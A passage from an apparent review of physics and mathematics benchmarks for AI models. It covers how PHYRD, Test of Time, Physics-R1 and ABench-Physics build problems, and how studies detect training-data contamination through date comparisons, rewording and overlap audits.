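4. Programs and AI models check the definitions and the steps of the derivation. A program can recompute a formula for particular numbers, which may expose a false general claim but cannot prove a true one.
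5. A solver attempts the problem from its statement alone, and reviewers compare the attempt with the reference solution and the scoring criteria. If they change the statement, a solver has to try again.

PhysReason's two-ball problem illustrates the third step. Suppose the balls bounce apart without losing energy instead of sticking together. The release height H and the string tension F don't change, because they depend only on what happens before the collision. Momentum is still conserved. But v′ = v/2 and ΔE = ¼mv² both relied on the balls sticking together. Now ball A stops, ball B moves off at speed v, and ΔE is zero, so a model that answers ¼mv² has solved the original problem instead of the altered one.

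Blind solving is a good way to find missing information, such as the unstated starting point in PRL-Bench's tensor-network task. It is less reliable at catching mistakes, since an AI solver may make the same ones as the AI models that reviewed the solution. The PHYRD paper doesn't identify the solver. If the solver was one of the tested models, repeated revision would tend to remove wording that this model misreads, which would raise its score. The paper also gives no error rate for the finished problems and reports no review by outside physicists.

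The appendices list the source papers but give no rule for choosing them, and the two tracks draw on very different literature. The 63 Reproduce problems come from only 16 papers. Seven of these papers, from 1997 to 2002, supply 26 of the problems. They deal with holography, a correspondence between theories of gravity and theories of particles, and include the paper in which Juan Maldacena proposed it. Textbooks and lecture notes have reworked these results for over twenty years. Of the 43 Discover problems, 37 start from preprints posted in July or August 2026.

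### A worked example: when four eigenvalues meet

One Discover problem starts from a paper on waves in a material made of repeating layers. A matrix describes how a wave changes from one repeat to the next, and certain basic waves are simply multiplied by a number, called an eigenvalue. The altered problem drops the material and keeps a 4×4 matrix C whose eigenvalues come in pairs, z and 1/z. Two parameters, u and v, determine the eigenvalues through z + 1/z, which equals 2 + u + v for the first pair and 2 + u − v for the second.

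The solver has to study projectors, which are matrices that pick out the part of a wave belonging to chosen eigenvalues. The matrix C + C⁻¹ multiplies the first pair's waves by 2 + u + v and the second pair's by 2 + u − v. Subtracting 2 + u − v therefore wipes out the second pair and leaves the first multiplied by 2v, so the projector for the first pair is

E₊ = [C + C⁻¹ − (2 + u − v)I] / 2v, where I is the identity matrix.

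If only the first pair's eigenvalues meet, u + v goes to zero while v does not. The separate projectors for the two eigenvalues then grow without limit, but their sum, E₊, stays finite, which is a standard result about matrices. The problem instead makes all four eigenvalues meet, so u and v both go to zero. E₊ then grows without limit too, because its denominator goes to zero and its numerator doesn't. When v is 0.0001, some entries of E₊ are around 10,000. The second pair's projector grows just as fast with the opposite sign, and the two still add up to I.

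A solver who carries over the standard result will get this part wrong. In the closed-book test, DeepSeek v4 Pro got all five parts right and GPT-5.6 Sol got four. But the tempting wrong answer comes from general linear algebra, and the source paper's subject, the effective density of the layered material, doesn't come up in the problem. A model therefore can't answer by recalling the paper, but the problem also can't show whether a model would wrongly reuse the paper's answer.

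### Scores on the two tracks

PHYRD reports subquestion accuracy (the average share of a problem's parts that a model gets right) and whole-problem accuracy (the share of problems with every part right). Each cell below gives the two scores in that order, and the results are as of October 2026.

| Model | Reproduce, closed book | Discover, closed book | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.3% / 68.3% | 91.1% / 74.4% | 95.1% / 79.1% |
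| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.9% / 65.1% | 82.7% / 55.8% | 91.6% / 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.3% / 52.4% | 57.6% / 18.6% | 71.9% / 39.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% / 54.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% | 69.4% / 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.7% / 49.2% | 63.4% / 23.3% | 74.4% / 37.2% |

A part earns credit only if it contains every conclusion and argument the problem requires, so remembering the final formula is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol got all four parts wrong in a problem about a theorem on gravitons published in 2019. This rule also makes whole-problem accuracy partly a measure of thoroughness. One Reproduce problem required finding the paths of light in a slightly distorted spacetime by two methods. DeepSeek completed the first method but only wrote down the equation for the second and stated that it gave the same answer, so it got no credit for that part. On Reproduce, 20 of GPT's 31 wrong parts were incomplete or unsupported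 in this way.

In the setting with tools, four of the models could run Python and search for papers, while GPT ran in its chat interface. On problems that a model answered in both settings, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 across all five models, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. In one conceptual error, DeepSeek concluded that three polynomials had a common root because each pair of them did. Each pair can share a different root, and checking the algebra by computer would not correct the inference.

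These changes can't show how much the tools themselves helped. Qwen's thinking budget was 32,768 tokens in the closed-book test and 262,144 with tools, so some of its improvement may come from thinking longer. GLM's subquestion accuracy rose by ten points mainly because, without tools, it had left six problems unanswered. On the other 37, its accuracy stayed at 69%.

### Why a lower score on Discover doesn't prove recall

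GPT's whole-problem accuracy rose from 68% on Reproduce to 74% on closed-book Discover, while Qwen's fell from 52% to 19%. This may be because Qwen had been relying on published results and GPT had not.

Other work makes the first half of this plausible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on descriptions of imaginary worlds with different physical laws. In the world with the most altered laws, the models almost always predicted the right direction of a change but often got its size wrong because they reverted to real-world formulas. None of the 15 runs in that world passed every required stage.

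This evidence is persuasive because of what the wrong answers contain. A low score alone would be much weaker evidence. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann et al., 2026), AI agents experimented in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws, and the strongest agents passed only half. That score is weak evidence that they fell back on familiar formulas, because working out unknown laws from data is hard even for someone with no old formula in mind. PHYRD sorts errors by type but doesn't count how many wrong answers match the source paper's result. Adding that count would be informative and take little work.

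The two tracks also contain different problems. Discover problems have 5.2 parts on average, and Reproduce problems have 4.4. If Qwen had kept its 84.3% accuracy per part, and errors were independent, the extra parts alone would have lowered its whole-problem accuracy by about five points. High-energy physics makes up 62% of Reproduce but 47% of Discover. Any model has also been trained far more on the methods of a famous 1997 paper than on those of a preprint from August 2026.

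However, the age of the papers may not explain much of Qwen's fall. Six Discover problems come from papers dated 2016 to 2024. Qwen solved none of them completely, but it got 57% of their parts right, about the same as on Discover overall. Six problems are too few to settle the matter.

GPT's rise is weaker evidence still. It solved 43 of 63 Reproduce problems and 32 of 43 Discover problems. The 95% intervals, roughly 56% to 78% and 60% to 85%, overlap so much that the rise could easily be chance. Even a real rise wouldn't rule out heavy use of memory on Reproduce, since the Discover problems might suit GPT better. GPT also ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other models, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Qwen's.

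### What a matched-pair test would look like

A better test would give each model two versions of the same problem, one with the published condition and one with a single change. One of the Reproduce topics could supply a pair. It concerns a black hole in anti-de Sitter space, where the curvature of space acts like a box. In four dimensions, a black hole with horizon radius r has temperature

T = (1 + 3r²/b²) / 4πr,

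where b is the curvature radius, in units that set the constants of nature to 1. The temperature is lowest at r = b/√3, where it equals √3/2πb.

The altered version gives the black hole an electric charge and holds the electric potential Φ at the horizon fixed, which replaces the 1 in the formula with 1 − Φ². The same calculation now gives a minimum of √3√(1 − Φ²)/2πb when Φ is below 1. For larger Φ there is no positive minimum, and the temperature can come arbitrarily close to zero. A model that answers √3/2πb has probably recalled the uncharged result or failed to use the new condition. This pair would need one more check, because physicists worked out the charged case in the late 1990s and the altered answer is therefore in the literature too.

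Suppose a model attempts 40 such pairs. It solves both versions in 20 pairs, neither in 6, only the published version in 12, and only the altered version in 2. If the change made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design in mathematics. It gave models the answer to a problem and asked for one of the original numbers instead. Some models repeated the original answer even though it was now part of the question. Many models also failed some problems they had solved before and solved others they had failed, so average scores could stay steady while many individual results changed. *MemoReason* (2026) similarly argues for pairing factual and fictitious documents through the same template, because otherwise a gap in scores may only reflect different tasks.

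Pairing doesn't make the two versions equally hard. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes changes that destroy a symmetry or some other property that made the original solution simple, which makes the problem harder even for someone who has never seen the original. Testers could control for this by making the same kinds of change to problems from unpublished work, where neither version's answer is in print. If scores fell just as much there, difficulty would explain the fall on the published pairs. Only a larger fall on the published pairs would point to memory.

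### More complete solutions than independent errors predict

GPT's subquestion accuracy on Reproduce was 88.33%. Under the qⁿ formula, which assumes independent errors, it should solve 0.8833⁴, or about 61%, of four-part problems. It solved 68.25% of all the Reproduce problems, more than a third of which have at least five parts. Applying the formula to the actual number of parts in each problem gives these predictions for whole-problem accuracy:

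| Model | Reproduce, predicted | Reproduce, observed | Discover (closed book), predicted | Discover (closed book), observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 68% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 54% | 65% | 38% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47% | 52% | 7% | 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 54% | 8% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 49% | 11% | 23% |

The observed figure is higher in all ten cases because wrong parts cluster in the same problems. On Reproduce, 18 of GPT's 31 wrong parts fall in seven problems. GPT had no wrong parts in 43 problems, whereas about 37, give or take two, would be expected if the 31 wrong parts were spread at random over the 279 parts.

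Uneven difficulty is one reason for the clustering. If all 63 problems were equally hard for a given model, the five models' scores imply that about four problems would be solved by all five models and about one by none. The actual numbers are ten and six. When a set mixes easy and hard problems, models solve more problems completely than their average accuracy predicts, which could also explain GPT-4o's unexpectedly high score on PhysReason's hard problems. The six problems that no model solved may be the hardest in the set, or they may contain faults. In one of them, all five models got exactly two of the four parts right.

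Errors also spread from one part to the next. In a problem about a vibrating string, Qwen found the right frequencies but treated their sum as the energy, leaving out a conversion factor. The missing factor also made its next energy formula incorrect, and Qwen got all five parts wrong. The other four models got all five right, so the problem wasn't especially hard.

A single hard part in an otherwise easy problem has the opposite effect, because one error is enough to make the answer incomplete. Of the 133 incomplete Reproduce answers, 78 missed just one part. Qwen had 21 of these and GPT had 13, which helps explain why Qwen beat its predicted score by only five points.

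### Dated additions, and training data from the same method

PHYRD plans to add dated problems from new papers and to keep the old versions so that people can still trace earlier scores. The dates will let anyone check which problems come from papers newer than a given model's training data.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a mathematics platform that already works this way. Every month, an AI model drafts questions from new preprints and a team member reviews them. The team retires sets that are no longer informative. One of MathArena's sets, BrokenArXiv, consists of published statements altered to be false, and models frequently produce purported proofs of them.

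Regular additions make scores harder to compare over time, because each new edition is a different test. If the best score rises from 60% to 70%, the models may have improved or the new problems may be easier. Running the same older model on both editions would help distinguish these explanations, but running every model on every edition is expensive. MathArena therefore uses a statistical estimate for some missing scores, based on other models' results. As with PRL-Bench, the protection weakens once the problems are online.

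*Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also used FormulaForest for training data, training small models on 17,577 tasks from its Reproduce pipeline. In 10,000 of the tasks, the model has to judge whether a proposed conclusion follows from some formulas, merely fits them or contradicts them. In the rest, it has to find the strongest conclusion the formulas support. The tasks come without answers. The small model writes text and learns from a larger model's predictions about that text.

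The PHYRD paper reports, as evidence that this data is valuable, that a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters went from 61% to 72% on FrontierScience's Olympiad questions. But an earlier round of fine-tuning had already brought it to 68%, and the other four points represent four questions out of 100, each attempted once. No comparison model went through the same training on other problems, so the gain could come from the larger model's guidance or the training method as much as from the tasks.

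The same model's score rose from 59 to 74 out of 100 on PHYRD-40, a separate set of 40 problems, and contamination could explain this gain. Invited scientists wrote the problems, but several of the specialties covered also appear in the Reproduce track, including celestial scattering amplitudes and the large-scale structure of the universe. If a training task and a test problem come from the same paper, the model has already practised the derivation it needs, even though no question appears twice. Liu and colleagues removed 21 problems from a coding test because they overlapped with the training data, but describe no such check for PHYRD-40.

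Liu and colleagues trained only small models, so the overlap between training tasks and test problems doesn't affect the scores of the five models tested on PHYRD. Later models are more likely to be affected, because they plan to publish the training tasks. Comparing the wording of questions would miss most of the overlap. It would be safer to divide the source papers before writing any tasks or problems, so that a paper used for a test problem never supplies a training task.

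## The Test of Time study: what publication dates reveal about contamination

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on material published before and after its training cutoff. The model can't have trained on the later material. If it scores lower there than on older material of the same kind, memory may have helped it with the older items. Researchers call this drop in scores post-cutoff decay.

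The date test works best when the answer is a simple fact. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gave models forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Every model with enough questions to compare was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events from before its cutoff. The test is harder to apply to research calculations, because a model trained on a paper may not recall its result or connect a question to it. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) applied the test to physics and mathematics papers, and the outcome depended on how they wrote the questions.

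### Turning theorems into questions

The study's method comes from *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025). An AI model searches papers for theorems with a single exact answer and rewrites them as questions. For example, a theorem that counts the triangles in a certain network of q points becomes a question with the answer q(q−1)(q−5)/48. Most theorems are excluded because they state an inequality or prove that something exists. Of 14,747 theorems in papers from mid-2022, only 280 became usable questions.

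RealMath's questions about these papers include the text before the theorem. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on papers from around the start of 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, than on papers from 2022. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues doubt that mathematics became easier, and suggest that developers train on a lot of mathematical text from shortly before the cutoff, which makes models more familiar with current topics. If so, knowing the topics and methods of a period helps more than having seen a particular paper.

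### Eight models and 26 months of papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues collected 20,277 papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. The physics papers came from five fields with many theorems, including general relativity, mathematical physics and fluid dynamics. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,690 multi-step questions, and a manual check removed 47, leaving 787 in physics and 856 in mathematics. o4-mini also graded the answers and was one of the eight models tested.

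The table gives each model's average monthly accuracy in physics before and after its cutoff, and the change in its mathematics accuracy. All eight models are now well behind the best ones.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics, before | Physics, after | Change in physics | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1% | 22.7% | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 31.3% | 36.2% | +4.9 | −3.5 |
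| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | 15.1% | 15.5% | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% | 40.5% | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 21.8% | 26.2% | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 21.6% | 26.7% | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | 14.3% | 16.8% | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% | +5.9 | +3.1 |

In physics, every model scored slightly higher on questions from papers published after its training cutoff than on those from earlier papers. In mathematics, six models scored higher and two scored lower. The 16 changes average +2.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78.

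That interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 changes as independent, when all eight models answered the same questions. Papers from February 2025 onward fall after every model's cutoff, so if the questions from those papers happen to be a little easier, all the scores rise together. For a single model, with about 30 physics questions a month, the 95% interval is roughly ±5 to ±9 points, wider than any of the changes in physics. Although the results are decent evidence against a large fall, they only weakly support a real rise.

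### One paper, two kinds of question

Zhang, Dev and colleagues then had o4-mini remove five meaningful terms from the abstract of each paper and asked models to fill in the blanks. One example is a 2024 paper on the convergence of random processes.

The multi-step question from this paper concerns a sequence of numbers between −K and K that only moves in one direction. Given a tolerance ε and a function g, the solver must find a bound N such that, from some position n at or before N, the sequence changes by less than ε over the next g(n) places.

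Such a bound comes from starting at position 0 and repeatedly jumping ahead by the value of g at the current position. If the sequence changed by at least ε during every jump, the changes would add up to more than 2K, the width of the allowed range, so at least one jump must cover a quiet stretch. The reference answer is the position reached after 2K/ε jumps, with that number rounded up.

However, this question has more than one correct answer. Any larger N works, and so does rounding 2K/ε down. With K = 1 and ε = 0.3, the reference answer uses seven jumps, but six are enough. Six jumps give seven starting positions (including 0), and seven changes of at least 0.3 would add up to at least 2.1, more than the range of 2. A grader could mark this better bound wrong. RealMath's rules exclude questions about bounds because they can have more than one correct answer.

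The fill-in-the-blank version requires no derivation. In one blank, the model must name the type of "sub- and supermartingales" (kinds of random process) to which the paper extends a well-known theorem. A model that has memorized the abstract can fill this in, and a specialist might guess it.

The study's physics example has problems in both formats. It is based on a paper about the "symplectic Schur process", a random process built from partitions of whole numbers. The first blank replaces the word "symplectic" and the fifth replaces the name of an algorithm, but a model can copy both answers from elsewhere in the abstract. The multi-step question, as printed, uses a function from the paper without defining it. Unclear questions like this may partly explain why 42% of 500 wrong answers the team inspected came from misreading the problem.

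### Scores on the blanks fell after the cutoff

Zhang, Dev and colleagues tested three of their models on blanks from 400 of the papers. An AI judge decided whether each answer matched the missing phrase.

| Model | Physics questions | Mathematics questions | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |

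These drops are small enough to be due to chance. Even if all 2,000 blanks were independent and split evenly before and after the cutoff, the 95% interval for each change would be about ±4 points.

Scores fell more on the RealMath papers, by 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. The same three models had done better on the newer papers when they answered RealMath's questions, so the same papers produced opposite trends in the two formats.

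The larger drops in performance look more like the effect of memorisation, but they come from comparing abstracts written more than two years apart. Filling a blank in a 2025 abstract may require a term that was rare in 2022. A model that doesn't know the new vocabulary will do worse on recent abstracts even if it never memorised an older one. Multi-step questions depend less on recent vocabulary and more on mathematical methods, many of which change slowly. The two formats may therefore show different trends partly because they require different skills.

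### Rewritten programming problems and news questions

The programming experiment changed the task less. It used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated problems from programming contests. Models had already done worse on its problems published after their training cutoffs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems with new names, settings and test values but the same underlying algorithm. For example, a problem about matching round parentheses became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear fall in accuracy after their cutoffs on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones.

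This result undercuts the team's first explanation. *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, attributed the missing decay to multi-step reasoning and recommended questions that require it as protection against contamination. But changing parentheses to brackets adds no reasoning steps. The 2026 version instead warns that a lack of decay does not mean a lack of contamination.

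Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. It changed the wording of the questions but not the answer options. GPT-3.5-turbo's fall shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4 went from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini's fall shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0. Answering a reworded question still requires knowledge of the event, so some decay should remain.

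### Tracing answers to training documents

Zhang, Dev and colleagues also looked for traces of source papers in a model. This requires knowing what the model was trained on, so they used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a small model whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one multi-step question from each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their estimated influence on the answer to each question.

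The influence of a document z is approximately

I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and L measures how badly the model predicts the document's text. The gradients ∇f and ∇L give the directions in which f and L increase fastest. Training on the document moves the parameters to lower L, so the score is high when the same change would also make the answer more likely. The matrix G adjusts for how sensitive the model is to parameter changes in different directions, and λ keeps the calculation stable.

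| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| First of 10,000 | 31 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| In the top three | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The difference is large, but some of it follows from the design. The answer to a fill-in-the-blank question is a phrase copied from the source paper, so training on that paper makes the phrase more likely. The analysis doesn't show whether the model would have answered correctly. It also has no questions from after the cutoff, so it can't show that performance doesn't decay after the cutoff when a model is known to have seen the source papers, although the paper cites it for that.

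The source paper ranked in the top three for ten of the multi-step questions, or a quarter of them. A document picked at random would have a 0.03% chance of ranking that high. Rewriting the questions weakened their connection to the source but did not remove it.

### Does rewriting remove the advantage as well?

If scores don't fall on newer questions, the date test can't show why. Models may gain nothing from having seen the source of a rewritten question, or they may gain something while the newer questions are easier by about the same amount.

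*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this from a controlled training experiment. The researchers trained the small model Olmo 3 on half of the problems in each of three benchmarks, using exact copies in some runs and versions with the same logic but different wording or details in others. They then tested the model on the original problems.

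| Benchmark | Before this training | Exact copies, same half | Reworded versions, same half | Reworded versions, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66% | 88% | 86–88% | 86–88% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46% | 63% | 55% | 54% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37% | 48% | 28–39% | 28–37% |

On MuSR, training on reworded problems helped about as much as training on the originals. On MBPP it helped about half as much, and on ZebraLogic it either barely helped or lowered performance. Rewording therefore doesn't reliably remove the advantage of exposure. The model trained on reworded problems and was tested on the originals, the reverse of the Test of Time study. It also trained on worked solutions rather than papers.

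The date test has another weakness, shown in the last column. On MuSR, accuracy rose just as much on problems with no counterpart in the training set. If training on old benchmark problems also helps with new ones of the same type, scores rise on problems from both before and after the cutoff. The benchmark would then overstate the model's general ability by 20 points, with no drop in accuracy after the cutoff.

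A more direct experiment would train two copies of an open model, one with the source papers and one without, and test both on the rewritten questions. The difference in their scores would measure how much exposure to the papers helps, and neither publication dates nor changes in difficulty would affect it.

### Drifting difficulty and uncertain cutoffs

Newer questions can also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to training. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dated puzzles from a web forum. All nine did worse on puzzles from May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. Three of the models had training cutoffs in June 2026, so their training data could have included the newer puzzles too, yet one of these three, Grok 4.7, had the largest drop, at 24 points. With only 56 new puzzles, the team could not separate the effects of exposure and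 difficulty.

In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests how well systems find the papers that inspired later research, the newer set was instead easier for every system, including a basic search program. The paper therefore compared each model's lead over the search program within each period, and found no sign that stronger models benefited from having seen the source papers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues acknowledge that newer papers may contain easier results, which could explain the rises in their own data.

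The study reports each model's change separately, but it could have corrected for differences in difficulty between months by comparing models, since it includes two from each developer with different cutoffs. Papers from November 2023 to June 2024 fall before o4-mini's cutoff but after o3-mini's. If exposure helps, o4-mini's lead over o3-mini should be larger on those papers than on later ones that neither model could have seen. An easy month would raise both models' scores, so its effect on the gap between them would mostly cancel out.

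A real effect might be too small to detect. If a model has memorized a fifth of the older papers, and memorizing a paper raises its chance of a correct answer from 35% to 50%, its average on older papers rises by three percentage points. Measuring a difference in accuracy to within two points would take more than 4,000 questions on each side of the cutoff.

Cutoffs are also less precise than the comparison assumes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, notes that the main training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but data from later training stages runs to May 2026. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff" for some models. The Test of Time study has only five months of papers after Gemini 2.5 Flash's cutoff. If later training included papers from two of those months, the model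 might have seen the source papers for about 40% of the supposedly unseen questions.

Exposure also doesn't end abruptly on one date. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests predictions of biological experiments, found that citation counts largely explained Gemini 3 Pro's apparent advantage on older work. Frequently cited results appear in many other papers, which gives a model more chances to learn them. This makes it hard to choose which dates to compare. Papers from just before and just after a cutoff are similar in difficulty, but the earlier ones have had little time to be repeated elsewhere. Using papers from several years earlier makes it more likely that the training data contains them many times over, though they may differ from new papers in other ways.

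### The date test on newer models

Several 2026 studies apply the date test to newer models, and most find little change. *PreScience* (2026), which asks models to predict the contributions of upcoming papers, compared each model's scores on papers from the month before and the month after its cutoff. On the benchmark's own scale, GPT-5.2 went from 5.71 to 5.60, Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.05 to 5.01 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4.90 to 5.06. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published findings, compared older and newer tasks within each difficulty group and found that agents did not consistently do better on the older ones.

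*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in performance on recent exams, even though the questions kept their original wording. Format alone is therefore not enough to predict whether scores will fall on newer questions. Whether models ever memorised the older questions may also matter.

None of these studies repeats the paired comparison of multi-step questions and blanks on physics papers. The newest models would also be hard to test, because little material has been published since their cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. At 30 physics questions a month, papers from July to November would supply about 150 questions for Opus, and the 95% interval for a change in its score would be about ±9 points.

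Testers can look for memorised text without relying on dates. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fragments of theorems and proofs from the source papers and asked for the missing parts. The completions were less than 9.6% similar to the originals, which the paper took as a sign of low contamination risk. This is good evidence that the models could not recite the papers, but weaker evidence that they had not learned the results, because a model can know a formula without being able to reproduce the sentences around it.

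## Physics-R1 and ABench-Physics: searching for copied problems and changing their numbers

Comparing scores by date, as the Test of Time study did, can only hint at contamination. Two more direct methods are to search the training text for copies of benchmark problems and to change the numbers in a problem to see whether a model can still solve it.

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) searched for copied problems to keep benchmark problems out of a training set. Yang was assembling the set from physics problems, many from Olympiads, to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

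### Three stages of matching

Yang's audit compares every training problem with every benchmark problem:

1. A program lists every run of five consecutive words in each problem. For each pair of problems, it divides the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in the two together. It flags pairs that score 0.4 or more.
2. An embedding model turns each problem into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The program treats the lists as directions in space and flags pairs for which the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.85. (Identical texts score 1.)
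3. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the flagged pairs and decides whether they are versions of the same problem or only share a topic. A rewording or a change of numbers counts as the same problem, and Yang removes it from the training set.

An invented pair of problems shows why the first stage is not enough:

- A block of mass 2 kg slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height 5 m. Find its speed at the bottom.
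- Someone lets go of a 2 kg crate at the top of a smooth incline 5 m high. How fast is it moving when it reaches the base?

Both answers are √(2gh), or about 9.9 m/s, but the problems never share more than two words in a row, so they score zero. Changing only the numbers can also let a copied problem pass the first stage. The block problem has 23 words, so it has 19 five-word runs. Changing 2 kg to 3 kg and 5 m to 8 m alters ten of those runs. The old and new versions then share nine of their 29 distinct runs, which gives a score of 0.31.

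The embedding stage would probably catch both copies. But it might also flag a problem about a rough ramp, where friction changes the solution, so the audit needs a judge.

### What the audit found

Yang first audited three public training collections against six benchmarks. The word-matching stage flagged nothing. The embedding stage flagged 9 pairs from a sample of UGPhysics, 66 from MMK12 and 4,846 from SciInstruct, a collection with about 42,000 physics and chemistry problems. The judge rejected all the pairs from the first two and confirmed 134 from SciInstruct:

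| Benchmark | Problems | Pairs flagged by embeddings | Pairs confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX (multiple choice, with images) | 1,000 | 703 | 46 |
| PhysReason | 1,200 | 2,687 | 36 |
| PhysUniBench (English) | 1,022 | 1,027 | 22 |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 692 | 130 | 15 |
| PhysOlym-A (Yang's own benchmark) | 500 | 163 | 8 |
| MMMU-Pro (physics) | 60 | 141 | 7 |

At most 3% of PhysReason's problems and 5% of PhyX's have a confirmed match, so recalling those problems could add only a few points to a score. The possible effect is larger for the 60 problems from MMMU-Pro. These matches don't show that any leading model trained on SciInstruct.

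The total of 134 could be too low or too high. Of the confirmed pairs, 53 have a cosine between 0.85 and 0.87, right at the cutoff, so a lower cutoff would probably have added more. But those 53 are only 1.5% of the pairs in that range, so all of them could be false if the judge mistakes 1.5% of merely related problems for copies. Yang made spot checks but didn't measure the judge's error rate against human-labelled pairs. The 17 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.95 are much more reliable, since the judge confirmed every pair in that range.

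Yang's own collection had more serious overlaps. It started with 14,294 records from nine sources, including PhysReason. A late round of checks removed 804 records, mostly because they matched PhysReason. After the full audit, 6,432 remained.

In a sample of 1,679 records from the original collection, word matching flagged 3.3% as overlapping with a set of 500 test problems, and all the flagged records were exact copies. Adding embeddings raised the share to 8.8%, and Yang treats the difference as paraphrased copies. But the 8.8% figure does not account for the judge, which rejected 97% of the SciInstruct pairs. The share also changes with the cosine similarity cutoff, from 4.7% at 0.90 to 27.1% at 0.80.

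### An audit needs the training text

An audit can rule out copied problems only for models whose training text the auditor can read. Yang's audit covers the data used to train the small model, but not the earlier training of the model it started from. It also doesn't cover the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 50% on OlympiadBench and 33% on PhysOlym-A. Yang attributes most of that drop to the audit and the novelty of the problems. But the problems come from Olympiad archives and training handouts on the public web, so Sonnet may have seen them. They may also be harder than OlympiadBench's, and about 14% of the reference solutions are marking schemes or figures that the AI judge can't use.

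Developers can search their own training data for benchmark problems, but finding few or no matches is weak evidence if the search only compares words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, searched for eight-word sequences shared with 208 benchmarks. It found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, and it acknowledges that this search misses paraphrased and translated problems.

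Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss. They looked for reworded copies of programming problems in the public training data of Olmo 3, then applied several developers' published cleaning methods to the copies they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. The data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set. Olmo 3's developers had screened for overlap, and have since fixed this.

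Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders sometimes check whether a model predicts the wording of a benchmark problem unusually well. But this check can fail if the model trained on a version of the problem with different names and numbers, as an example in *DVD* (2026) shows.

### ABench-Physics: the same problem with new numbers

*ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 400 fixed problems at graduate or Olympiad level and 100 easier problems whose numbers can be changed to test models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the fixed problems in July 2025, at 43%. All the answers are numerical, with a tolerance of 1%.

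The problems come from textbooks and exams. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the scenarios, people reviewed the results, and one or two annotators solved each problem independently. For the 100 variable problems, a program changes the constants in the reference solution to produce three variants of each problem with the same physical model.

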